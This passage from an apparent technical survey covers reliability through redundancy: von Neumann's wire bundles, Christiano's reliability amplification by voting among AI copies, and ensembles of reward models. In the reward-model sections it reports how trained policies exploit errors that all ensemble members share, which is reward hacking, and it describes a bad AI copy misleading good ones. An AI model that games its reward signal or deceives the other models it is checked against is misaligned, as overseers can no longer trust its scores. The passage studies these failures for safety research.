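His more practical construction replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do. This works if each part fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about three out of ten billion.

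These limits apply to the parts that check the votes. When a reliable program counts the votes, the human error rate is η in the formula, and voting helps whenever η is below 50%. The stricter limits apply if people or fallible models also check the votes, because mistakes can then occur at every stage.

Von Neumann's results depend on parts failing independently. His design shuffles the wires in each bundle between stages, because wires that split from the same source carry the same errors. He warned that without shuffling, a machine that feeds outputs back into itself could preserve its mistakes. Gács (1986) notes that stored information decays during a computation, so a machine has to keep repairing it.

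Von Neumann also called his assumption of a constant failure rate "unrealistic", because a part may fail more often on some inputs. If each copy is wrong 70% of the time on a given input, even perfect voting raises the error rate to 78%, and a second round raises it to 88%.

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar method for AI systems called *reliability amplification*. He was considering how to build a more capable system from many calls to a weak one. If each call has a 1% chance of going badly wrong and one bad call spoils the result, ten calls combined fail about 10% of the time. His remedy is to have three copies of the system discuss each decision, propose one action each and vote on which proposals they approve.

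If each of three copies is bad with probability 1%, at least two are bad only 0.03% of the time. The difficult case is a single bad copy, which occurs about 3% of the time. If the two good copies always recognise a good proposal, they outvote the bad copy. If they can't tell the proposals apart and one wins at random, the group fails about 1% of the time, the same as a single copy.

Voting also requires the copies to agree on an answer, but open-ended questions may have many good ones. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy picking at random. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree on one, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A long plan adds another problem, because the copy that proposed the first step may be the only one that can finish the plan. The copies would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

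Christiano's argument also requires copies of roughly equal ability, since a much more capable bad copy could mislead two good ones. It treats each copy as either good or bad on every input, and leaves inputs that mislead most copies as a separate problem. He supported the proposal with reasoning instead of experiments.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* handles disagreement among a group of models by allowing the group to give no answer. Its guarantees hold if more than half of the models are good, even when an adversary controls the rest. They also depend on how much the good models' likely answers overlap. If the overlap is small, the method may often abstain. The method doesn't provide a way to obtain a majority of good models.

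### Ensembles of reward models

Developers apply the same idea to reward models by training several and combining their scores, usually taking the average or the lowest. Suppose each of five models overrates a different 1% of answers by 5 points. Their average overrates each of those answers by only 1 point, so a policy gains much less from exploiting them. If all five models overrate the same answers, their average still overrates those answers by 5 points.

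Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models for training language models and for choosing the best of several answers. A policy optimised against one reward model often failed to score better under another trained on the same comparisons. Ensembles reduced this problem and did better than single reward models. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members shared one pretrained model and differed only in their final training.

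Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that all the members rewarded, because every member had learned from the same comparisons and made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as members are added, the policy approaches the one that would be best under their average reward, so it will still be biased if that average is biased.

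Disagreement among the models in an ensemble doesn't reveal the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides each model's error into a shared part and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the second part, which is the only part that makes the models disagree. A shared error does no harm if it adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, because the ranking stays the same. Shared errors that favour some answers over others are dangerous, and they can occur even when the models agree perfectly.

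Methods that use disagreement as a warning can miss errors that every annotator shares. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree or when simulated annotators score it differently. In small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, this cut cases of reward exploitation by up to 93.6%. The method depends on errors in the reward tending to be larger where disagreement is larger. An error shared by every annotator produces no disagreement, so the reward keeps its full weight.

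More varied ensembles also require more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that require less, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. A likely drawback is that any fault in the shared part affects every member.

### When the learner's own parts fail

A learner can also mishandle good feedback because one of its own components is faulty. For example, Griffith and colleagues had to tune Advise's exploration by hand because its value learner was overconfident.

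Erskine and colleagues' version of Advise has a similar weakness. It assumes that the uncertainty in each Q-value shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried the action. After 100 tries, the assumed uncertainty is a tenth of its starting value, whether or not the Q-value is close to correct. The designer must also choose the starting value. Because the program also uses its own policy to judge trainers, a confident mistake in that policy can lower its estimate of a trainer's reliability when the trainer is right.

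Deep Policy Shaping, from *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extends Advise to tasks where the learner almost never visits exactly the same state twice. A neural network, the method's fallible component, learns from the labels and predicts whether each action is good in states the teacher has never judged. The designer must supply C, which the training formula uses to allow for wrong labels.

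The network can still memorise wrong labels and apply them to new states, so the researchers limit its predictions to a range around 0.5 that narrows over time. At first the range is 0 to 1, so the network can rule an action out completely. Once the range narrows to 0.25 to 0.75, the network can favour one action over another by at most 3 to 1. Narrowing the range protects the learner from a bad network, but it also gradually removes the network's influence even when its predictions are good.

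The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, with about 1,000 labels from a simulated teacher. The table shows how much feedback changed the total reward compared with the same learner without a teacher. DQN-TAMER, the method it was compared with, combines TAMER with deep Q-learning. The averages are over 100 random choices of training settings, and the best results come from a search over ten.

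| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, average | DQN-TAMER, average | Deep Policy Shaping, best | DQN-TAMER, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

The averages matter more for human teachers, since few people would repeat their lessons while a developer searched for better settings. On average, Deep Policy Shaping gave a statistically clear improvement over learning alone only when every label was correct. When 60% of labels were correct, it did about as well as the unaided learner, while DQN-TAMER did clearly worse. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, 1,000 labels at that accuracy are about as useful as 40 correct ones, which leaves little for the network to learn from. Wei and colleagues gave the program the true value of C each time, so the test doesn't show what happens when the program's estimate of C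 is wrong.
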